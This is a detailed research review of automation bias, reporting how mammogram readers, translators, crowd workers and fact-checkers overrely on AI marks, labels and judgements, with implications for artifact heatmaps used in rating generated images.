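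That reassurance had been reasonable in the trial, where each set of 60 cases included between 7 and 13 with no marks, and only one or two of those were cancers. In the new set, 27 cases had no marks and nine were cancers. The readers do not seem to have noticed the change. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards, but five of those ten thought the marks had been more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. By contrast, the people judging faces in the study by Boyd and colleagues were barely swayed by verdicts that were wrong nine times out of ten. An aid that misses errors gives a reader fewer chances to notice its failures, because she learns of a missed cancer only if she finds it herself.

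An experiment that Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published in July 2026 avoided the problem of unequal groups by testing the same people twice. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes it. Ten readers judged 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious regions and gave each a score. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled for further tests) fell from 71% to 39%, an overreliance of 32 points. Everyone did the unaided reading first, but practice or memory of the cases would probably have raised the second score.

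False flags did much less damage. On healthy cases where the tool had outlined something, the readers' median accuracy rose from 21% to 39% with the aid. In one published example, six of the ten readers marked a healthy mammogram as suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the aid, even though it had outlined three regions. The scores beside those outlines were low (35%, 35% and 10%), which may have helped to reassure the readers. Chen and colleagues advise toolmakers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false flags on their own.

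### How much an unmarked image should reassure

Whether a reader is right to relax when nothing is marked depends on how often unmarked images contain a target, which depends partly on how common targets are. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an aid. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, recounts a well-known demonstration in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the displays, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one display out of a hundred. A common explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before answering "present". A missing flag might cause the same two changes, so an aid could add to the problem.

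Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested the combination on people without medical training. In one experiment, 24 people looked for a particular cancer that the experimenters had inserted into normal mammograms. A red box surrounded 60% of the cancers, was in the wrong place for another 20%, and was absent for the remaining 20%. A separate group of 24 did the task without the aid.

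| | Cancers missed when half of the images had one | Cancers missed when 2% of the images had one |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (separate group) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box elsewhere | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, people with the aid missed about two and a half times as many of the unmarked ones as people who never had an aid. The overall miss rate with the aid was 11.5%, weighted by how often each of the three kinds of cancer appeared, so the boxes did not improve detection overall even though they marked most of the cancers correctly. When cancers were common, the unmarked ones were easy to find with or without the aid.

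In the rare condition, images without a box were less likely to contain a cancer. Of the 5,000 images, 3,750 had no box, and only 20 of those contained a cancer. That is about one in 190, compared with one in 50 for the whole set and one in 16 for the images with a box. Participants took an average of 0.67 seconds to answer correctly on unmarked images without a cancer, while the unaided group took 0.93 seconds on cancer-free images. This suggests that participants searched unmarked images less, although the evidence is indirect and comes from two different groups. Searching less was a sensible way to save time for anyone who considered all mistakes equally bad, because "no cancer" was the right answer for more than 99% of the unmarked images.

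In a later experiment by Kunar and colleagues, people with the aid did not miss more of the cancers it left unmarked. Participants now looked for several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign. When masses were rare, people without an aid missed 20.0% of the cancers, and people with the aid missed 16.3% of the cancers that had no box. But the people with the aid were also much more willing to report a mass, which may be the only reason they missed fewer cancers. They reported one on 32.2% of the unmarked images that contained none, while the unaided group did so on 13.1% of its empty images.

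The same task with common masses allows a fairer comparison. The unaided group had reported a mass on 10.8% of the empty images and missed 8.5% of the cancers. In a further experiment with the aid, people reported a mass on 6.9% of the unmarked empty images and missed 14.6% of the unmarked cancers. Their miss rate was about 6 points higher, though they were also slightly less willing to report anything. Across all these experiments, the harm from a missing mark ranged from roughly zero to about 16 points and depended a good deal on how readily people answered "present".

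An explicit all-clear seems to be worse than no mark. *The message matters* reports four experiments on mammogram search in which the software gave a written message about the whole image instead of marking a location. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software had detected a cancer. In the other two, every image came with a message, so participants sometimes read that no cancer was present or likely. People missed more cancers both when the message was absent and when it wrongly gave the all-clear, but the aid had a larger effect when every image had a message.

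### Where people look and what they decide

Eye tracking can show whether people look less at what the aid leaves unmarked. Marks certainly change where they look. *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2015) reports that CAD led radiologists to look at polyps in colon scans sooner, but they also spent longer on each scan. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no outlines to 34 seconds with four or more. An aid can therefore lengthen the examination without increasing the attention given to unmarked areas.

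For cancers that the AI had missed, readers in Chen's experiment made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with the aid and 0.47 without it. Fixations averaged 0.54 seconds with the aid and 0.56 without it. These drops of 6% and 4% are statistically reliable but small, whereas sensitivity on the same cases fell by almost half. If the two gaze measures reflect how thoroughly people searched, less searching probably doesn't explain most of the fall in sensitivity. However, neither measure shows whether readers looked at the cancer, and they could have missed part of the breast entirely even though the averages fell only slightly.

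Laboratory studies with untrained people suggest more clearly that aids reduce search. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) had people look for a letter T among Ls. According to Kunar and colleagues, the study found that people missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones. Kunar also cites its eye-movement data as evidence of overreliance. She describes another experiment in which people first searched an image without marks. They covered less of the image when they knew marks would follow than when none would, so merely expecting an aid can reduce search.

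An aid can also change what people decide about something they have already found. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants had to find masses and then classify them as cancerous or benign. They were more likely to call a cancer benign when the aid had marked a different location. Because they had already found the mass, reduced searching cannot explain the mistake. The effect appeared in only some of the same laboratory's experiments, so it is less certain than the rise in missed targets.

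*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised an assessment after seeing an AI's output. BI-RADS is the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. When residents changed the grade itself, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their first judgement, or something else, including unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A reader who becomes more confident without looking again has no new evidence from the image. These reasons are self-reported, and people judging faces were poor at reporting how much predictions had influenced them.

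Neither explanation accounts for all of this evidence. The faster answers and narrower searches in the laboratory point to less search, while the shift towards "no recall" in the British trial and the misclassified masses point to clearance. Trained readers' sensitivity fell sharply but their gaze changed little, so for them clearance is at least as likely as less search. Settling the question would require a record of which missed cancers they had looked at.

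### Whether experience protects people

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale while seeing suggested grades they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

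| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures include no unaided work, so they allow only a rough estimate of overreliance, using the same copying model as for the faces. A reader who copies a share s of the suggestions and has an unaided accuracy of U is right on s + (1 − s) · U of the cases with a correct suggestion and on (1 − s) · U of the others. The difference between the two columns is therefore s, which is 60%, 57% and 37% for the three groups, above the 15% to 35% estimated for people judging faces. The same equations give unaided accuracy of about 49%, 57% and 72%, and overreliance of 30, 32 and 27 points. If the model is roughly right, the most experienced radiologists did better under wrong suggestions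 mainly because they were better at the task, and the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy nearly as much as anyone else's. The model assumes that the cases with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard, which may not be true.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks, some of which wrongly flagged harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the absence of an effect in the most experienced group is a rough estimate.

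The wrong answers in these two studies were ones the aid displayed. A specialist who sees a mark on a normal vessel can use her expertise to inspect that spot and reject the mark, but when the aid misses a cancer, she has no mark to inspect. The readers Alberdi and colleagues tested all worked in breast screening, yet they recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers than unaided readers did. Experience may therefore protect people better against false flags than against missing ones, although no experiment described here compared the two in the same readers.

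### False claims beside unlabelled photographs

Some social media platforms label AI-generated images, which might lead people to trust anything unlabelled. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this on 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. Each person saw 24 posts, each with a caption and an image, and judged whether each post's main claim was true. Half the posts had photographs taken by people and half had AI-generated images. In each half, six claims were true and six were false.

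One group saw no labels. A second saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-generated image. For a third group, the labelling was wrong on one in three posts, so two of every six AI-generated images had no label and two of every six human-made images had one. Both groups that saw labels read in the instructions that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated. The labels gave no information about whether the claims were true, because each kind of image appeared with as many true claims as false ones.

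Höltervennhoff and colleagues considered three possible effects of labels. People might become more careful about every post, become more careful only about labelled posts, or treat a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The results came closest to the third. The percentage-point changes below compare the group without labels with the two labelled groups combined. They are calculated for an average person and post from the rounded coefficients of the study's statistical model.

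| Image | Claim | Change in correct answers with labels | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | about +3 points | 3.47 | < 0.001 |
| AI-generated | True | about −5 points | −4.22 | < 0.001 |
| Made by a person | False | about −3 points | −3.15 | 0.002 |
| Made by a person | True | about +1 point | 0.33 | 0.740 |

Labels helped people reject false claims beside AI-generated images, but they also made people reject true ones. People found false claims beside ordinary photographs more believable, although those posts had not changed. Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without. Their sensitivity, a measure that adjusts for any general tendency to answer "true" or "false", was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

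The three-point rise in belief is far smaller than the losses on unmarked mammograms, but it is harder to explain by reduced searching, because the caption and image were both in full view and there was no hidden fault to find. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed the platform would label every false claim, a pattern known as the implied truth effect. They also suggest that labels may draw people's limited attention to the dangers of AI-generated images and away from ordinary misinformation.

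The last row of the table shows almost no increase in belief in true claims beside photographs. If people had taken a missing label as a sign that nothing was wrong, they should have believed those claims more often too. The result fits better with people thinking less carefully about the photographs, which would lead them to accept more false claims without making true ones more convincing. The evidence for this explanation is weak, however, because the loss of sensitivity did not differ reliably between photographs and AI-generated images. An earlier study of labels on headlines, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found no effect on unlabelled items.

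The mislabelled posts are the closest match to an error that an aid fails to flag. People who saw some AI-generated images without labels were worse at rejecting the false claims beside those images than people who saw all the AI-generated images labelled (z = −4.27), even though many participants doubted the labels. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed AI-generated images without one. The question may have prompted that answer, but the finding suggests that distrusting an aid does not stop people from using it.

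### From scans and posts to artifact heatmaps

A heatmap shown on every image is like a message shown on every mammogram. A rater could easily read a map with no coloured areas as an explicit all-clear. The experiments in *The message matters* suggest that this would increase overreliance, compared with an aid that appears only when it has found something. The colour scale may add to the overreliance, because a faint patch looks like a weak warning even when it marks a real fault that few people noticed.

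Mammography is a poor guide to the size of the effect with generated images because cancer is rare. Suppose that 90% of the images in a batch have an artifact, and that the aid flags something in 70% of the faulty images and 20% of the clean ones. Then 77% of the unflagged images still have an artifact, and an attentive rater would soon learn not to rely on the absence of a flag. If a better generator leaves artifacts in only 10% of images and the aid flags faulty and clean images at the same rates as before, only 4% of the unflagged images have an artifact, which gives the rater a reason to stop searching. Better generators could therefore make overreliance worse even if the aid does not change. Overreliance can also occur when faults are common. Two thirds of the cases in Chen's experiment were cancers, and the readers still lost 32 points, perhaps because they had learned their habits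 in screening, where cancer is rare.

An image can also contain several faults. In the experiments by Alberdi and by Kunar, marks away from the cancer were false, so a reader who rejected one still had nothing to report and a reason to keep looking. An image rater may instead report a distorted hand that the heatmap correctly flagged, then move on without noticing a faulty ear. The mammography results do not show whether a correct flag reduces the search for a second error, and with heatmaps, a correct flag alongside an unflagged error may be the more common situation.

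Image raters also work under different pressures from radiologists. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman causes worry and perhaps a biopsy, so she has good reason to want strong evidence. A rater who clicks on a harmless shadow loses a second or two, unless her employer checks her work against other people's, so the absence of flags might affect her judgment less. But she has more reason to cut her search short, since payment per image rewards speed. The kind of fault matters as well. A rater who has seen a sixth finger hardly needs the aid to confirm it, so the danger with clear faults is that she will not look. With a subtler fault, such as an odd fold in a sleeve or a shadow at a slightly wrong angle, she may look straight at it and decide it is acceptable because the map is empty.

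The label study is less like image rating than mammogram reading is, because its participants judged claims instead of searching for errors. But it shows a risk that the mammograms could not, since participants drew conclusions about truth from a label that described only where an image came from. A rater might similarly take an empty artifact map as a sign that the image matches its prompt. If the prompt asked for four cups and the image showed three flawless ones, even a map that caught every artifact would be empty.

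## Pre-marked errors in translations and tables

A translation, like a generated image, can contain several errors at once, whereas most of the mammography experiments focused on a single cancer. Some translation evaluators also work much as a rater with an artifact heatmap would. They receive a text in which a machine has already marked suspected errors, edit the marks, and then score the whole text.

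### Error spans filled in by a machine

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this procedure on translations from English into German. They started from Error Span Annotation, in which the annotator highlights each error, labels it minor or major, and scores the passage from 0 to 100. In the aided version, a program called GEMBA first uses GPT-4 to list errors, which the interface highlights. The annotator can change the severity of a highlight, remove it, or add new ones, and then scores the passage without a suggested score. Zouhar and colleagues hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, to judge 13 translations of each of 207 passages averaging 18 words.

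GEMBA favours recall, the share of real errors that a marker catches, even though this produces more false flags. The reasoning is that an annotator can dismiss a false flag with a click or two but has to read the whole passage closely to find a missed error. This argument is only about time, and it depends on annotators actually dismissing the false flags and still reading the rest when the screen is full of highlights.

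Later work also suggests that these markers miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that two automatic markers, one of them a version of GEMBA built on GPT-4o, covered only 36% to 49% of the errors that unaided people had marked. A marker can also flag many spans and still miss errors. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025), a standard marker flagged about 37,600 spans, compared with 24,500 flagged by people, and marked about twice as many as major, but some of the extra flags may be false.

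With pre-filled spans, the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. That sounds like a halving of the work, but the time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, or about 10%. The output contained 1.63 marked errors per passage instead of 0.45, so most of the saving per error comes from dividing a similar amount of time by a larger number of errors, many of which the machine had supplied. (The unaided figures do not quite fit together, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 is 129, so Zouhar and colleagues presumably averaged them in different ways.)

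### What annotators kept, deleted and added

| Errors the machine marked | Share of passages | Annotators deleted at least one | Annotators added at least one | Annotators changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.8% | – | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 28% | 19% | 62% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 31% | 29% | 54% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 38% | 32% | 51% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 31% | 35% | 54% |

Adding up the full version of this table gives roughly 0.3 deletions and 0.4 additions per passage, compared with 1.5 pre-filled spans. Annotators therefore kept about four fifths of the machine's marks. Some of the deletions and additions mark the same error in a slightly different place, because annotators could only move a span by deleting it and drawing another.

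Annotators who saw the pre-marked errors kept about 1.2 marks per passage, nearly three times as many as unaided annotators made in total. Either the unaided annotators missed many real errors or the aided ones accepted many false flags. The average score also fell, from 81.8 without the marks to 76.7 with them. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the highlights primed people to see the translation's faults. That amounts to anchoring by the highlights, though it may have made the scores more accurate.

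*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the unaided annotators missed real errors. Its raters were professional translators who regularly mark errors, and they used a more detailed scheme that also records the type of each error. Working from scratch on news texts translated from English into German and from Chinese into English, they marked 2.7 times as many errors as two automatic markers did. One of the markers was GEMBA, and the translations came from the same year's competition as those that Zouhar and colleagues used. Such texts evidently contain many errors, though this does not prove that the ones GEMBA marked were real.

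Riley and colleagues then gave raters a finished set of marks to edit without saying where it came from. The marks were the rater's own, another person's or a machine's. The table gives the results for English to German as percentages of the marks the rater started with.

| Source of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept as they were | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 10% | 6% | 83% | 41% |
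| Another rater | 21% | 12% | 67% | 55% |
| A machine | 25% | 28% | 48% | 202% |

Raters didn't know which marks came from a machine, so the heavier editing in the last row reflects the marks themselves, not suspicion of AI. Raters added two new errors for every one the machine had marked, so they kept searching. It is harder to tell whether they searched as well as they would have without the marks. For every 100 machine marks, unaided raters found about 270 errors, and aided raters ended up with about 277 (245 in Chinese to English). If the unaided raters' 270 included every error the machine had correctly marked, about 195 were other errors, close to the 202 that aided raters added. If the 270 included only half of the correctly marked errors, about 232 were others, and aided raters missed some of those. The published averages are consistent with a modest loss, but rule out one close to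 the size of the fall in sensitivity on unflagged cancers.

Agreement between annotators rose in both studies, but the rise is much better evidence of improved ratings in Riley and colleagues' study. Zouhar and colleagues report that the correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533 with the aid. But both annotators had seen the same highlights, which would tend to raise agreement even if the ratings were no better. Riley and colleagues compared aided raters with others who had reviewed their own unaided marks. On English to German, the two groups ranked pairs of translations the same way 63.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% when the first group worked unaided. On Chinese to English the gain was negligible, from 52.8% to 53.0%. Zouhar and colleagues also found that aided scores for individual passages correlated better than unaided ones with a separate set of expert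 annotations. The pre-filled marks seem to have improved the ratings a little, at least for translators working with a decent error-marking system.

### Errors the machine left unmarked

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias, meaning blind acceptance of the machine's suggestions, was low, partly because annotators made as many edits at the end of the job as at the start. That rules out growing complacency but not a constant level of it. They also cite as support that annotators usually added nothing where the machine had marked nothing, which they read as confirmation of its high recall. Annotators who assumed that unmarked passages had no errors would have produced the same figure. A fair test would compare it with how often unaided annotators marked errors in those same passages, which the published table doesn't give.

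The study's best evidence comes from errors planted in 12 of every 100 passages. The machine had not marked these errors, and each annotator also saw the same passages without them.

| | Unaided | With pre-filled spans |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Marked more errors in the damaged version | 54% | 61% |
| Scored the damaged version lower | 86% | 76% |

Aided annotators marked more of the unflagged errors, which is the opposite of overreliance, but they lowered the score less often. The highlights may have changed what people reported more than what they noticed. Many unaided annotators evidently noticed the damage, since they lowered the score, but did not highlight it. Seeing existing highlights may have led aided annotators to think they were expected to mark errors, so they could have reported more even if they noticed slightly less. The groups were different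 people and scores vary by chance, so this is only a possible explanation.

The damage was also obvious. In one example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended in nonsense about squirrels. An image rater would spot a hand growing out of a lamp just as easily, so the result is little evidence of how raters would handle subtle flaws, such as an odd fold in a sleeve.

Annotators became warier for a while after seeing the machine fail. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document before a planted error and 73% in the document after it. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that people remained alert to the machine's mistakes. The drop shows that an obvious miss lowers trust in all the marks, including the correct ones.

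In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted less obvious errors, such as a missing "not", swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. Twenty-four professionals corrected translations from English into Italian or Dutch, either without highlights or with highlights based on a model trained on human error marks, the translation system's own uncertainty, or other translators' edits. The trained model highlighted six of the 13 planted errors in both languages, and translators who saw its highlights corrected 78% of these, compared with 61% without highlights. It missed three errors in both languages. Translators who saw its highlights corrected 36% of these, compared with 39% without highlights, but the rates varied widely between the three errors. For example, all six translators without highlights fixed an unwarranted addition to the text, but only half of those who saw the model's highlights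 did. With six people per condition and three errors, the results can't show whether the highlights caused overreliance.

Sarti and colleagues also made the comparison that was missing from the study of heatmaps on synthetic faces. They matched each set of highlights against the edits of translators who had never seen them, to find out where people would have edited anyway. Dividing their published figures gives the share of the unhighlighted text that people edited.

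| | Never saw the highlights | Saw the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| English to Dutch | 11–12% | 6–8% |
| English to Italian | 3–4% | 8–14% |

When they had highlights, the Dutch translators changed less of the unhighlighted text, which could mean that they searched it less or judged it more leniently. The Italian translators edited more of both the highlighted and the unhighlighted text. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part, but each condition had only three translators per language, so the habits of a few individuals could also explain the difference. Most translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing. A few said that errors the highlights missed had led them to disregard the highlights and check every sentence.

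Some professionals also accepted false error marks. Riley and colleagues inserted major-error marks at random places where none of three earlier raters had found an error. They expected raters to keep almost none. On average, raters left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few raters accepted far more than the rest, including one who kept 78.8%. An image-rating team could add a few false patches to its heatmaps to identify such raters.

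### Skipping what the machine considers correct

If people rarely add marks to passages the machine left unmarked, an evaluator can save money by not showing them those passages. Zouhar and colleagues tested this on their finished data in two ways. They either gave every unmarked passage a score of 100 or dropped the passages that the machine had left unmarked for most of the translation systems. Both methods cut the work by almost 25%, or about 52 passages per system, and left all but one of the comparisons between systems unchanged.

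If annotators skip passages where the machine marked no errors, they will miss any errors in them. Annotators who did read such passages found errors in 12% of them, or about six passages per system, and skipping would count these passages as perfect. The true number is probably higher, because these annotators had seen that the machine marked nothing. Skipping also removes the evidence that would show the marker getting worse, so anyone who skips should still send a random sample of the unmarked passages to people who work without the machine's marks.

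If annotators miss about the same number of errors from every system, the ranking should stay the same, because it depends on differences between averages. But a system whose errors the marker tends to miss could rank too high. Both GEMBA alone and the aided annotators ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method may favour systems built on the same model as the marker. They suggest using two different models, though this would help little if both miss the same errors. They also advise against using the aided annotations to test automatic metrics, since the annotations are biased towards the metric that supplied the marks.

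The loss matters more when the ratings train a generator, because a generator learns from individual images rather than from averages. Image aids may also leave far more unmarked than GEMBA did. One of the VLMs in the earlier tests detected fewer than 5% of real artifacts, so raters who skipped every image in which it found none would miss nearly all the faulty ones.

### When disagreeing takes effort

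In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found people much more willing to leave a machine's errors in place. They asked 2,784 American crowd workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value "according to the AI", and the workers judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three values were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. Only the remaining seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

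The experiment varied two other things, making eight groups in all. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

People who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer of the AI's values, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. For accuracy to rise by 2 points even though they accepted more wrong values, false rejections must have fallen by roughly 5 points or more. In a model that adjusted for personal characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the fall in rejections remained. The extra work probably raises the amount of doubt people need before they object, which reduces both correct and mistaken objections. Whether that is harmful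 depends on which kind is more common. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the values and another supply the corrections, so that objecting takes no more work than approving.

Neither the first three screens nor the bonus affected what people did on the other seven screens. Beck and colleagues suggest that the early screens may have had no effect because people already held firm beliefs about AI or because they checked each value afresh. Nobody told them which values were wrong, so only those who caught the early errors had any reason to change their minds. Three screens also gave them much less experience with the aid than a rater might gain over months of use.

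Attitudes towards AI mattered more, and Beck and colleagues call them the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a six-question survey on their attitudes. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong values and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. Participants who had not taken the survey behaved like the more favourable half of those who had, so a typical crowd may lean towards accepting the values it is shown.

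Whether hiring sceptics would help depends on how often the aid errs. Suppose that sceptics accept 30% of wrong values and reject 25% of right ones, while enthusiasts accept 40% and reject 20%. If four of the seven values are wrong, as in this experiment, sceptics judge 72% of values correctly and enthusiasts 69%. If only one value in ten is wrong, enthusiasts are more accurate, at 78% to about 75%.

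The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it is unclear how much of the acceptance was deference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. Many people would probably have got those wrong on their own. An image rater who accepts a physically impossible shadow may likewise not know where the shadow should fall.

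### Why the results differ

Accepting the machine's output has opposite effects in the two tasks. A translator who accepts every mark reports too many errors and too low a score, while a crowd worker who accepts every value makes too few corrections. Zouhar and colleagues looked for bias mainly in the errors that annotators failed to add, and found little there. If overreliance was present, it could just as well have been in the false flags that annotators kept, which the researchers had no way of counting. Annotators could trust the flags too much and still notice errors elsewhere.

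Disagreeing was also easier for the translators. They could remove a highlight in a click or two, whereas half of Beck's participants had to search a table for the right number. The translators were also better equipped to disagree because they were professionals in the language they were judging, although the rater who kept nearly four fifths of the false flags shows that expertise is no guarantee. They also gave a score at the end, which gave them a second way to register doubt that Beck's participants lacked. An annotator who noticed an error but didn't bother to mark it could still take points off, as many of the unaided ones apparently did.

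An artifact heatmap marks faults, as the translation highlights do, so a rater who trusts it would tend to be too harsh where the map is coloured and too lenient where it is blank. Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who could edit the marks. Raters who can only look at a heatmap cannot record that a patch is wrong. If the form also demands a written reason for each new fault, adding one takes more effort than leaving the map alone, and Beck's results suggest that raters would then add fewer faults, both real and imaginary. Software for editable marks is already available for text. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free evaluation tool that offers pre-filled error spans as a standard option and can also display images.

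A statistical correction can undo some of the deference afterwards. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes that people who label objects in images lean towards confirming a proposed label, and describes a correction that subtracts an estimated bias δ from the share A of people who accepted the proposal, then rescales the result. In simplified form,

corrected share = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

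This correction reverses the copying model from the face experiments, with δ as the share of people who copy. If 80% of raters accept a flag and δ is 0.3, the corrected share is about 71%. The correction needs a good estimate of δ, which may differ between raters and between easy and hard cases. It also works only on proposals that raters have voted on, so it can't recover an artifact that the aid left unmarked and the raters overlooked.

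## A fact-checking assistant shown with different parts removed

The translators saw only highlights, but a VLM can give an image rater an answer, an explanation, a score and a pointer to part of the image. If such an aid misleads people, experimenters can remove parts of it to find out which one is responsible. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this with a fact-checking assistant in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025).

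### The task and the assistant

Raters hired online judged whether individual sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. One example was the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Raters could search the web with or without the assistant. Three people trained in fact-checking had also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

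The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, and selected word-for-word quotes as evidence. It then explained how the evidence related to each claim and judged the claims and the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common judgement. The confidence score was the share of the remaining outputs that gave that judgement. If 20 of 33 usable outputs judged a sentence accurate, the assistant's judgement was "accurate", with a confidence of 61%.

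On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual unaided raters 75.1%. The main comparison used only the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues chose these sentences because a developer could accept the assistant's confident judgements and pay people to check only the rest. Combining the two in this way gave the right answer on 89.3% of the full set, though that figure is probably slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same data.

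### Which parts helped and which misled

Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups and recruited raters for 256 hours of work in each. One group worked unaided, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results and the selected evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of reasoning, judgement and confidence, and those that saw the reasoning always saw the evidence too. The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite judgements. Every version of the assistant came with warnings that it could be misleading.

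The team looked for overreliance by separating the items the assistant got right from those it got wrong, as Bridgers described in *Scalable Oversight* (2024), a talk about the project. The table splits the items the same way, using the assistant's overall judgement even for groups that never saw it. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages and regression coefficients.

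| Shown to raters | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

(One figure caption puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but the statistical results repeatedly give 67.3%, which also fits the figures in the other two columns.)

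Evidence without a judgement was the only display that significantly raised total accuracy. It raised accuracy by 8 points where the assistant was right and did not lower it where the assistant was wrong. Search results alone made no significant difference (68.7%), so the benefit seems to have come from the selected quotes. Adding the reasoning and judgement raised accuracy by about 15 points where the assistant was right but lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. Because the assistant was right on only three sentences in five, the two effects largely cancelled.

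The harm from the full output is better established than the benefit of the evidence. Accuracy fell when the assistant's judgement was wrong (p < 0.001), and evidence improved accuracy overall (p = 0.023). The improvement would not pass a standard correction for the nine comparisons with the unaided group, which would require a p-value below about 0.006. Evidence alone was also not significantly better overall than evidence with reasoning and a judgement.

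Where the assistant's judgement was wrong, showing it with its confidence significantly lowered accuracy, by about 9 points (regression coefficient −0.356). Showing the judgement alone did not have a significant effect, and neither did showing the reasoning without a judgement. But the coefficients for the displays without a significant effect ranged from −0.172 to −0.343, or falls of about 4 to 8 points, so the judgement alone may have done nearly as much harm as the judgement with confidence.

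Raters who saw the confidence score beside the full output overrelied by about 15 points, even though the score was never above 62% on these 280 sentences. The instructions described the score as the likelihood that the assistant had reached the right answer, so scores this low gave raters a reason to distrust the assistant in general. But the scores varied little within this set, so they were little help in telling its good judgements from its bad ones.

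*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, raises the possibility that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer. These raters did not always defer. To reach 86% accuracy where the assistant was right by copying alone, they would have had to copy about half of its judgements, and their accuracy where it was wrong would have fallen to about 30%. It fell only to about 45%, so they must have rejected wrong judgements more often than right ones. The quotes may have helped them do so, but the raters did not catch enough of the errors.

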